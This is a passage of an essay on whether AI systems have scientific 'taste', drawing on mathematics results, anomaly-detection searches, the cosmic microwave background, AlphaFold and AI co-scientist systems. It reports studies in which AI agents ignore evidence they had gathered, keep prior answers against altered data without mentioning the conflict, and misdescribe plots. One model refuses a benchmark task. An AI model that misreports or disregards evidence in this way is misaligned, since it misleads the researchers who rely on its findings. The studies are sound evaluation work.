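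Models also fall short when experts are the standard. In *IdeaTaste*, Baig and colleagues found that model judges were worse than experts at comparing proposals for AI safety research. The paper also cites experiments by Si and colleagues in which experts rated ideas from models and people. The models' ideas were rated higher at first, but the gap narrowed once researchers carried the ideas out.

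The blinded reviews support the same conclusion, since reviewers scored AI proposals only 4 points below the human papers on presentation but 20 points below on expected success. An idea that reads well can still fail for reasons that someone familiar with the experiments would have foreseen. Systems trained on ratings of untested ideas may therefore learn what impresses readers rather than what works.

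### Many copies of one researcher

A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model, so it matters that they don't all choose the same problem. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) describes an experiment in which 120 frontier AI agents each chose a project in AI safety. Their choices were as concentrated as if they had split evenly among about 60 projects. If 120 agents chose at random from 60 projects, about 119 of the 7,140 possible pairs would share a project.

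The agents spread out much more when they used a random draw. Each agent divided the field into 5 to 10 options, weighted each by how much promising work it contained, and used a random number generator to pick one. The agent then divided that option in the same way, and repeated this until it reached a single project. The choices were as spread out as if the agents had picked evenly at random from about 890 projects, which would leave only about 8 pairs of agents with the same project. Listing the options and then choosing a favorite made no clear difference.

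Agents can crowd onto one project even when each has chosen well. An agent working alone should choose the best available project, but copies with the same knowledge will tend to choose the same one, and the fiftieth agent on a project adds much less than the first. According to Fantl, people spread out far more than agents do. Scientists have different training, equipment and obsessions, so a community can explore widely even if its members never think about coordination. Mojica, for example, kept working on salt-loving microbes partly because he was in Alicante.

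More knowledge would not obviously solve this problem, since every copy would have it. Assigning projects at random solves much of it without requiring taste, although agents sometimes get projects they rate as mediocre. Fantl's group could not measure how much is lost as a result.

The group later wrote a web page advising agents to use this method, and its experiments with the page's title show how easily agents' choices can be influenced. When the title was an instruction to draw a project at random, 4 of 20 GPT-6 Astra agents followed the method, compared with 15 of 16 when the title answered the question the agents had searched for. A well-titled article might also sway a human researcher, but it could sway thousands of identical agents at once.

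### Mathematics in 2026

General AI has achieved the most in mathematics, almost entirely on problems that people had already posed. In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra produced ten advances, including solutions to three more problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had set the model to work on ten questions whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. In Anthropic's work on cryptography around the same time, a person set even the level of ambition, telling Claude that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

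A much larger release followed on October 6. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given a newer internal model about 4,000 problems. The papers concern 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The results include 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. Ranking problems requires judging their significance, but ranking famous open problems is easier than thinking of a new one, because a model can read what mathematicians have written about the famous ones.

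People also choose the problems for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that working mathematicians proposed the unsolved questions in FrontierMath and an editorial board checked that each was notable. The questions also had to have answers that a computer could verify. Models that solve them show great skill, but people had already judged which questions were worth solving.

Cheap attempts also reduce the need for one part of that taste, the ability to sense in advance whether a problem is solvable, which Polanyi thought scientists had to have. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failures cost about as much as successes, trying all 4,000 problems would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. At that price, a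 company can attempt them all to find out which are solvable, even though the model fails on nine out of ten, but a biologist cannot do the same with 4,000 clinical trials.

The results do show something like experimental taste, because the model had to choose its own methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says that this trick and two papers based on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) reports that mathematicians were also beginning to see surprising connections between subfields in the models' work on an Erdős problem. These are small examples of what Fodor described, in which the deciding fact comes from an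 area nobody thought to check.

The models in *IdeaTaste* rarely arrived at the approaches that people chose, but a much more capable model from OpenAI found approaches to hundreds of mathematics problems that people had failed to solve. Mathematics also gives a model much better feedback, since a proof either works or does not. *IdeaTaste* therefore does not show that general models are always weak at finding approaches.

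One result may also involve a choice of problem. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero within a strip where a coordinate called the real part runs from 0 to 1. It states that every such point has a real part of exactly 1/2. Before Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis in November, OpenAI's model proved that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, this excludes an eighth of the strip on each side, where mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

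OpenAI says only that this proof did not come from its standard procedure, which leaves open whether the model chose this goal by itself while attempting something harder. If it did, it made a good choice that most experts would have advised against. If somebody at OpenAI gave it the goal, the proof is evidence that the model can solve problems, but not that it can choose them.

### Models that ask their own questions

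There is much less evidence about models that pose questions. A research agent that worked through 700 open Erdős problems solved one completely and then led its human partners to a more general result. Mathematicians often find new problems by generalizing a theorem, but this is one of the most routine ways to find them, because the original theorem shows where to look, and Lenat's AM also had rules for generalizing.

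According to a short item on gentic.news, Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, went further and said on the company's podcast that its internal agents now ask questions good enough to inspire research papers. This would be important if it holds up, but Bubeck has an interest in the claim, and it is hard to assess without seeing the questions. It would also help to know whether mathematicians outside the company found them interesting, how many questions the agents asked, and who picked out the good ones. If people selected ten good questions from ten thousand, the result would mostly reflect their taste rather than the agents'.

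In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted an essay on the social network Mathstodon predicting that OpenAI would soon make a similar claim about "Bel", the internal model that Leech and colleagues credit with the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The essayist expected OpenAI to announce signs of research taste and say that Bel could start from one problem in a mathematician's area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in that person's research program.

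Even if Bel could do this, it would have only part of a mathematician's taste. It would have to recognize which problems are related and worth solving, and no earlier result in mathematics shows that a model can do that reliably. But the mathematician would already have chosen to start the program, and that choice took years to prove worthwhile. In a harder test, researchers would give the model no starting problem and, some years later, ask mathematicians whether anyone had taken up the questions it raised.

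Mathematicians disagree about how long people will keep making such choices. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to produce a lot of interesting mathematics and argue that people should concentrate on understanding, judgment and vision. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, assumes that AI will soon be clearly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics, which would presumably include posing questions. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports being only about 50% more productive with AI, even though it can often do hours of work in minutes, because doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems to prove and reorganizing the results, and AI is still bad at some of the steps.

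Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, gives a reason why solved problems now reveal less about taste. Mathematicians long treated the ability to prove important theorems as a sign of other abilities, such as thinking like a mathematician and teaching others to do so. That was reasonable when only well-trained people could prove such theorems, because someone who had spent twenty years learning to do it had usually also learned which questions were interesting. A model can learn to prove important theorems without learning which questions are interesting, so people now have to test the two abilities separately.

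The standard for a good question is also less clear than the standard for a proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. If Thurston was right, a question is good when answering it helps people understand something, and a model might generate thousands of difficult theorems without asking a good question.

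### Not enough, or not yet?

None of these results refutes the generality view, which doesn't imply that every general system has taste. Broad models don't yet choose better, perhaps because taste requires something besides generality or because these models aren't general enough.

Some evidence suggests that more knowledge alone won't help models choose better problems. Four of the six models in *IdeaTaste* may have seen some of the 2026 papers in training, but they matched fewer human ideas than the two that could not have seen them (about 14% of the human level against 26%). Telling the agents more about their field barely changed how closely their ideas followed human research. In Fantl's experiment, the agents used frontier models and still chose similar problems. But matching human ideas and choosing varied problems are both imperfect signs of taste, and a much more capable model might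 use the same knowledge better.

A lack of suitable training explains more of the evidence. Tong and colleagues' judges apparently improved because they learned in training to use knowledge they already had. Companies can quickly reward a model for correct proofs and working programs but not for good questions, so models are probably worse at asking good questions than at writing proofs and programs.

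This explanation doesn't fully support either side. If it takes special training to turn broad knowledge into taste, generality alone is not enough, and a system could be general in most respects and still have poor taste. But the training has worked on models that were already broad, so its success doesn't show that taste can be built from a narrow base.

The suggestion that models are not yet general enough is harder to test. OpenAI's model solved problems across most areas of mathematics, a range that no living mathematician has. It may still lack things a scientist gets from a career, such as years of watching her own projects fail, or the ability to keep learning from them. Researchers could test these explanations by adding one of the missing things and seeing whether the model's questions improve. But defenders of the generality view have to name the missing ability beforehand. If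 their only evidence that a model isn't general is that it asks dull questions, they have made taste part of the definition of generality, and no experiment could then show that one is possible without the other.

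## Whether noticing anomalies and judging significance can be done narrowly

Once an experiment is running, a scientist has to spot an odd result, decide whether it is a mistake, and work out whether it matters. Each step takes different knowledge, and narrow systems are much better at spotting odd results than at the other two steps.

### Finding the odd ones out

Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together, record far more collisions than anyone could look at. Physicists usually search for a particular hypothetical particle, so they could miss one that nobody has thought of. The ATLAS Collaboration (2023), in *Search for new phenomena in two-body invariant mass distributions*, instead used a neural network to pick out unusual collisions.

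The network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. ATLAS described each collision with 1,287 numbers, such as the energies of the particles that came out. The network reduces these to 200 numbers and tries to recover the original 1,287. Its error is

loss = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₂₈₇ − y₁₂₈₇)²] / 1,287

where each x is an original number and each y is the network's reconstruction of it. With so little room, the network has to rely on patterns that most collisions share. It learned from a random 1% of the collisions, nearly all of them ordinary, so it rebuilds ordinary collisions well and strange ones badly. A large loss therefore marks a collision as unusual, and nobody has to tell the network what a new particle would look like.

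ATLAS ran the network on 166 million collisions. The loosest of its three thresholds kept about 1.4 million of them, or just under 1%. That was too many to examine one by one, so the physicists relied on what they knew about how particles break up. If particles of a new type break up into the same two things, the combined mass of the two will be about the same each time, and a graph of the masses will have a bump. The physicists checked nine such graphs. The largest bump was not statistically significant and did not appear at the stricter thresholds, so the search found no new particle.

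The physicists also tested the network on simulated particles from five speculative theories. Some of these, including one kind of dark matter, produced collisions so similar to ordinary ones that the network gave them low scores, even though such events would be important.

Astronomers have had more success. O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive with a program that learns from people what counts as odd. They started with three pictures of planet-forming disks seen edge-on. The program ranked other images by oddness, the astronomers labeled more of them, and the program trained again. After training on 375 odd images and 1,025 ordinary ones, it could process the whole archive in two or three days.

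The astronomers inspected the 5,000 highest-ranked images and looked the objects up in the literature. They found 1,176 new oddities, including 417 merging or interacting galaxies, but no new examples of the disks they had set out to find.

This is an impressive result for a narrow system, but people did much of the judging. For example, astronomers taught the program to ignore crowded star fields that earlier software had mistaken for single objects. Most of the finds were also anomalies only in the sense that they were rare. They didn't conflict with theory, since astronomers already knew that galaxies collide.

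### A thousand flags

Even an excellent detector leaves a lot of sorting to do. Suppose it examines a million events, of which ten are worth pursuing. It catches 99% of those ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

useful flags = 0.99 × 10 ≈ 10

false flags = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

The detector returns about 1,010 flags, and only about 1% of them matter. Its error rate is tiny, but there are so many ordinary events that false flags far outnumber real finds. For half the flags to be worth pursuing, the detector would have to flag only about one in 100,000 ordinary events.

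One person could check all the flags in about a month if each took ten minutes, but would need almost twenty years if each took a week in the laboratory.

A second anomaly detector could remove nearly all the false flags if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but in practice both may flag the effects of a scratched lens or a loose cable. ATLAS got around this problem by looking for bumps in the data, which appear only if the same anomaly occurs many times. That method wouldn't help with a single strange galaxy, which somebody has to look at and think about.

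### The noise in the horn

The discovery of the cosmic microwave background shows what this thinking can involve. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, were preparing a large horn-shaped antenna to measure faint radio waves from the Milky Way. Radio engineers express noise as the temperature of an object that would give off the same amount. When the antenna pointed straight up, it picked up 6.7 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The atmosphere accounted for 2.3 of these, and the antenna and the ground for about 0.9:

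6.7 − 2.3 − 0.9 = 3.5 kelvins of unexplained noise

Penzias and Wilson's measurement had an uncertainty of about 1 kelvin, so the excess was hard to dismiss. Edward Ohm, a Bell engineer, had found a similar excess with the same antenna in 1961, but his uncertainty was about as large as the excess, so he had little reason to pursue it. Penzias and Wilson could be more confident because they compared the antenna with a reference source cooled by liquid helium.

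Penzias and Wilson spent months looking for a mistake. The noise was the same in every direction, so it did not come from New York City or the Milky Way. It did not change with the seasons, and it did not fade, as it would have if it came from particles left in space by a 1962 nuclear test. They taped over the antenna's riveted joints, which made little difference. They also removed two pigeons that had been nesting in the horn and cleaned up the droppings, but nearly all the noise remained.

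By then they had good evidence that the noise was real, but no idea what it was. The explanation came from Robert Dicke's group at Princeton, which thought that the universe had once been hot and dense and that radiation from that time should still fill space. This radiation cools in proportion as space expands. In modern figures, it has cooled from about 3,000 kelvins to about 2.7, because the universe has expanded about 1,100-fold since it was released. Dicke's group was already building a receiver to look for the radiation.

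The two groups found each other by chance. Penzias mentioned the noise to another radio astronomer, Bernard Burke, who had heard about a talk by Jim Peebles, a theorist in Dicke's group. Penzias telephoned Dicke, and the two groups published their papers together in 1965.

| Step | Knowledge it used |
|---|---|
| Flagging the noise | How much noise the antenna, the ground and the atmosphere should produce |
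| Ruling out a mistake | Radio engineering and astronomy, but also cities, nuclear tests, rivets and pigeons |
| Seeing why it mattered | The physics of an expanding universe, and who was working on it |

A simple program could have done the first step, which only required subtracting the expected noise from the measured noise. Ruling out mistakes took the most varied knowledge, because anything that touches an instrument can disturb it. Nobody writing software for a radio antenna would have thought to include pigeons as a possible source of noise. This is a modest example of Fodor's claim that any fact may turn out to be relevant.

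Repeating a measurement with different equipment can rule out many mistakes without anyone having to think of them. Dicke's colleagues soon measured about 3 kelvins with their own receiver at another wavelength. A narrow system could recommend such a repeat for any odd result. But repeats are expensive, and a thousand flagged results would each need one.

The third step took expertise in cosmology, which is a narrow subject. A system trained only on cosmology might have recognized the noise from a description, but nothing would have prompted a system monitoring the antenna to provide one. Burke supplied the missing connection between the two specialties without having worked out the theory himself.

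Wide reading might also have helped Penzias and Wilson identify the radiation they found. Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted leftover radiation at about 5 kelvins in 1948. In 1964, two Soviet physicists, Andrei Doroshkevich and Igor Novikov, identified the Bell antenna as a good instrument for detecting it. Penzias and Wilson knew of neither paper. A general system that had read both might have made the connection in minutes if it had treated the prediction as credible, which few physicists did.

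### Experimental taste against human experts

Jaffe and Sherburn provide the best measurements of how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. In TasteVal's eight tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 runs the experiments that each human or AI participant proposes. In a typical task, which they published as an example but did not use, participants choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of good training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

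They recruited 24 experts and had at least two attempt each task. The best attempt became the standard for that task. They then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times per task, with up to 40 hours of computing on one chip for each attempt. The score is

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time

where both times are measured to the same result, the final score of whichever participant did worse. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 on two tasks average to 2.

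Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. It refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed its multiplier.

The best models' multipliers have doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent progress has therefore come more from reaching good results quickly than from reaching better ones.

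Despite these scores, Jaffe and Sherburn judged the models worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. They meant whether an improvement was larger than chance variation, which belongs to the step of ruling out mistakes, not to judging importance. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each varies with a standard deviation of

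s × √(2/n)

Suppose s, the standard deviation of scores across runs, is 0.5 points, and a new method scores 0.6 points higher than the old one. With one run of each, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.71 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. With nine runs of each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.24 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

The strongest human experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. These weaknesses have little to do with breadth, since a very narrow program could follow a rule like "measure the noise first."

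Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model check the originality of 540 submissions from 18 models. It judged that none contained a newly invented component, and it found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts' submissions contained none either. Of these, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% substantially changed a known method. The tasks may not have required an invention, so this is weak evidence that models are less inventive than people.

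Scientists doing ordinary research aren't given a precise measure of success. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models because the experts had seen the rule. Both models usually created their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that matched its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which was often a poor guide.

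Noticing a surprise requires an expectation, so another of their experiments tested how well models predict results. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments and asked them to predict the scores. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. These models can therefore notice large surprises, but they probably miss some smaller ones that a better forecaster would catch.

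All of these models were general, and people had chosen every problem. TasteVal therefore shows that general models can have good experimental taste, but it does not show whether a narrow model could too.

### A simulator with something missing

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether AI models notice that their own tools are wrong. An AI agent heats a simulated plate and estimates how well it conducts heat by fitting a simple model of heat flow to the temperatures. In some tasks, the heat-flow model leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. It can still fit the measurements almost perfectly while giving the wrong conductivity, and the only clue is a faint pattern in the small remaining errors.

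The agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. The score, for which lower is better, is

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

with both measured on a logarithmic scale. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66, because it is both narrow and wrong.

When physics was missing, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the truth 94% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2's 99% of the time. For the other seven models at their normal settings, the figure was between 20% and 62%. Opus 5.5 rose from 62% to 97% when allowed to reason at much greater length. Telling models to widen their ranges made no difference, because their main problem was bad estimates.

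In one practice task, the plate conducted heat better as it got hotter, but the simple model left out this effect. Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly every time and reported a conductivity of 1.2. Astra also tried gentle heating, where the omission caused little error, and reported the correct value of 0.70.

When Astra did not name the missing physics, its ranges still contained the true value 82% of the time, because it had found conditions in which the simple model worked. A system can apparently handle an anomaly well without explaining it. That is good enough for measuring conductivity, but it would not have been enough for Penzias and Wilson, because their discovery was the explanation of the anomaly.

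The task required knowledge of heat flow and measurement and little else, so a narrow system might well learn to do it. But the two models that did it reliably at normal settings were among the strongest general models. Weaker general models failed, so broad knowledge alone wasn't enough.

### When knowledge gets in the way

Kuhn described people who took a red six of spades for an ordinary card because they expected one. Language models have made similar mistakes. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly altered well-known datasets and asked models to plot the data and describe the graph. In one dataset of diamond prices, they made larger diamonds cheaper. According to Posit, the data-software company that published the work, no model reported this. Claude Opus 4.5 described a strong positive relationship between size and price, the opposite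 of what the graph showed.

The three models in the first test could read graphs, since they described 67% to 85% of them correctly when the columns had neutral names, but they scored below 10% on the altered famous datasets. Couch and Altman (2026) report in *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* that the best score on the altered datasets rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

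A harder test from Posit (2026) used subtler flaws, such as a stuck sensor or a few missing values filled in along a straight line. The best models caught only 16% of them. Posit mostly blames poor vision, since the models consistently report flaws that are only slightly more obvious. Models were also less likely to notice a flaw when they had added a fitted line to the graph, which they sometimes did without being asked. *Radar* (2025) planted errors in data tables and found that the leading models of the time did much worse on the flawed tables.

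Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give the clearest evidence that broad knowledge can interfere with noticing anomalies. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells and altered copies of the data, either deleting the evidence for the correct answer or changing the data to support a different one. Three Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% with no data at all, so they could often rely on what they already knew.

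When Zhang and Li changed the data to support a different answer, the models followed the data in only 61% of runs. In one run where they had deleted the crucial gene, the agent noticed that the gene was missing and chose it anyway. Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless labels, and the share of runs that followed the changed data rose from 58% to 93%.

A good biologist might also distrust data that contradict well-established biology, but she would say so. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. The questions also made the models choose an answer. When Zhang and Li let them reply that the data were insufficient, the models were less than half as likely to give the old answer once the evidence for it was gone.

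A system that knew nothing about genes would have to rely on the data, as the models did when the names were hidden. But it could not notice that the altered data contradicted decades of research, which is the anomaly a biologist would care about. Noticing a conflict between data and expectations requires giving weight to both, which is hard without knowing the subject.

People also overlook what they aren't looking for. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (chi-raag, 2025) describes a study by Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher in which students analyzed data that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. Students with specific hypotheses to test were much less likely to notice the gorilla than students who explored freely. A narrow detector with no hypothesis, like ATLAS's autoencoder, has an advantage here.

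### Seeing without following up

Noticing something is of little use to an agent that then ignores it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) left complete solutions to tasks where agents could find them. On one set of computer tasks, agents came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. On a set involving everyday apps, one model read in 97.5% of runs that a command would return the full solution, but used the command in only 0.5%. Some agents may have thought that using the solution would be cheating, so these figures probably exaggerate their lack of curiosity. The study also did not test the best models available.

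Engländer and colleagues also compared two versions of one model, one fine-tuned only on the everyday apps and the other on a broader set of tasks. The narrower version completed more app tasks on its first try (44% against 35%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% of runs against 6.3%). This fits the idea that narrow training makes a system better at its job and less responsive to surprises. But the evidence is slight, because a system that is better at the tasks also has less need for the planted solution.

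Cui (2026), in *InquiTree*, planted false results in simulated neuroscience projects. Many models from 2025 did little better than guessing when they were shown the false results in isolation and asked whether they were valid. During a long project, some caught fewer than half of them. Cui takes this as a sign that their judgment got worse, but the comparison is misleading. Catching a false result in a project meant asking to repeat the study, and models rarely asked to repeat a study whose result was true. A model that asks to repeat 30% of the studies with false results and 2% of those with true results distinguishes them much better than guessing would.

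*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight areas of science. In 68% of the runs analyzed for reasoning, the agents ignored evidence they had gathered. They revised their conclusions after a contrary result in only 26%. The three models tested included GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also did badly in the heat experiments. Astra and Fable 5.2 succeeded in those experiments, which suggests that the problem is less severe in the newest models, at least on short tasks.

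### Can an agent learn from what it sees?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026) that language models have something like tacit knowledge but stop acquiring nearly all of it after training. When he gave ChatGPT part of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012, it correctly named him as the author but could not explain how it had identified him. The numbers that store this knowledge are fixed once training ends, whereas a scientist's brain keeps changing as she works, so she forms hunches about her experiments long before she can explain them.

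An agent on a long project must rely on notes, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Lee compares this to hiring a different temporary worker every week and having each one leave instructions for the next. The instructions can include facts and plans, but not a hunch that nobody has put into words. Since he thinks original insights develop from such hunches, he expects people to do the deep thinking for at least the next few years.

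*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) similarly argues that agents explore by varying their attempts at random, and that to be curious they would have to keep a model of the subject, improve it with each observation and use it to decide what to try next.

Lee is probably right that a long project can produce knowledge that is hard to write down. The Glasgow physicists needed weeks beside their Moscow colleague to learn to measure sapphire. But important anomalies are often easy to record. Penzias and Wilson could have described theirs in a sentence, and a new worker could have taken over the search from good notes. Astra and Fable 5.2 also learned enough from a few new experiments to work around a faulty simulator, without any change to their weights.

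Lee's objection also applies less to narrow systems than to general ones. O'Ryan and Gómez's program retrained whenever the astronomers labeled more images, so it kept what it learned from new observations. A laboratory can retrain a small network like that every night, but it can't do the same with a frontier language model.

An agent might combine the two. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025) had teams of language models analyze particle-physics data by writing code to run standard tools, including machine-learning systems. Such an agent could train a small detector on each day's results and save it as a file for its successors. The file would hold patterns that nobody had put into words, although Lee assumes an agent's files cannot hold such patterns. The agent would still have to work out what the detector's flags meant.

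## How far scientists directing narrow tools can carry research

Scientists have directed narrow AI tools for years, and their results help us judge the human-direction view. The best results are very good, but most come from problems that people picked because they suited the tools.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Laboratories can easily read the order of the amino acids, but finding a single shape by experiment can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Biologists had wanted to predict the shape from the sequence for about fifty years before AlphaFold did it, so people had already chosen the problem.

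People had also settled what would count as an answer. In a public contest called CASP, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and judges compare the predictions with the measurements. Kohli (2026), who leads Google DeepMind's science program, recalls in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that the first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but was too inaccurate to be useful. The team redesigned it, and the second version essentially solved the problem in 2020. DeepMind has since released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and over three million scientists have used them.

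Choosing this problem for AI took taste too. Kohli looks for "root node" problems, whose solutions would open the way to many others, and prefers those that specialists expect to resist ordinary methods for at least ten years. Protein structure also met the three conditions for a suitable problem that Hassabis (2024) included in his Nobel lecture. AlphaFold learned from the results of decades of experiments that had cost about $20 billion, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*

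AlphaFold is strong evidence that a narrow tool can do excellent science when people supply the research taste. It is weaker evidence that narrow tools can do the same in the rest of science, because few problems have an agreed question, an exact way to score answers, and $20 billion worth of data.

David Ricks, the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, makes a similar point about his own industry. *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026) quotes him as saying that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the kind of problems in drug discovery. He was speaking loosely, but if drug discovery consisted of 1,000 problems that each took the same amount of time, a tool that solved one of them instantly would save only 0.1% of the total.

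Ricks thinks language models are poor at biology and chemistry because they learn from human language. He wants many more narrow models, each for one kind of prediction, and doesn't conclude that his industry needs general AI. Somebody would have to decide which models to build, and most of them would start with much less data than AlphaFold had. If each of the other 999 needed data as expensive as AlphaFold's, the data would cost about $20 trillion in total. Most would surely need less, but the cost of data may help explain why there have been few AlphaFolds.

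### More suggestions than anyone can test

A narrow tool can also help with experimental taste. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in Vienna who later built SciMuse, had spent months with his colleagues trying to design an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. He wrote a program called Melvin that assembled standard laboratory parts into possible experiments, and it found a design overnight. Krenn's supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, noticed that the design was asymmetric even though the state was symmetric, and thought a bias toward symmetric designs had kept the group from finding it.

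Melvin could only combine optical equipment, yet it did better than several experts on this problem. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine that the group could have found the design too, "but we didn't." The physicists had chosen the state they wanted to produce, and then needed four years to make the experiment work.

In materials science, the gap between suggesting and testing is much wider. DeepMind's GNoME predicts which arrangements of atoms would form stable materials. By Kohli's account, it found 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. DeepMind considered this equal to about 800 years of progress, but that estimate treats a prediction as a finished discovery. Kohli acknowledges that people still have to make and test the best candidates. A laboratory that made one material a day would need more than 1,000 years for all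 380,000, and many stable materials are useless, expensive or toxic. GNoME has made choosing well more important, because somebody has to pick the few hundred materials worth making.

### General systems with a goal from people

General systems can take over more of the choosing from scientists. For example, Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, use language models to read the literature and propose hypotheses. Nature published papers on both in May 2026.

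In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. People chose the disease and limited the search to 2,300 approved drugs. Cancer specialists then picked five of the system's 30 leading candidates, and three of the five worked against leukemia cells in the laboratory. All three already had some evidence in their favor. Gottweis and colleagues also asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this cancer. Experts again chose which to test, and one of their three choices, KIRA6, had a clear effect.

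KIRA6 is less promising than it may sound. It halved the growth of one type of leukemia cell at 10 nanomolar, well below the 180 nanomolar that did the same to non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three types of leukemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to halve their growth would harm the non-cancerous cells even more.

Co-Scientist's most famous success was on a question that two microbiologists at Imperial College London, José Penadés and Tiago Costa, had already answered but not published. They asked the system how certain pieces of DNA, some of which carry genes for antibiotic resistance, spread among so many species of bacteria. In two days it reached the explanation that had taken them far longer to find, that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses, and ranked it first. However, the microbiologists already knew that the question was worth asking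 and had an answer. Penadés told Quanta Magazine that asking the question is "the most valuable thing" and that he didn't know whether a machine could ask a very good one.

Robin made more of the choices. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, and decided to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. It chose a laboratory test and ranked 30 existing drugs.

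The researchers tested five candidates from the top of the list. They used fluorescent beads instead of the debris Robin had suggested because the beads were easier to get. One drug worked. Robin then proposed an experiment to see which genes the drug affected, along with a second round of candidates. The best of the ten tested was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma.

| Choice | AlphaFold | Co-Scientist (leukemia) | Robin |
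|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | People | People | People |
| The general approach | People | People | Robin |
| Possible answers | AlphaFold | Co-Scientist | Robin |
| Which answers to test | People | People | People, from Robin's ranking |
| The follow-up experiment | People | People | Robin |

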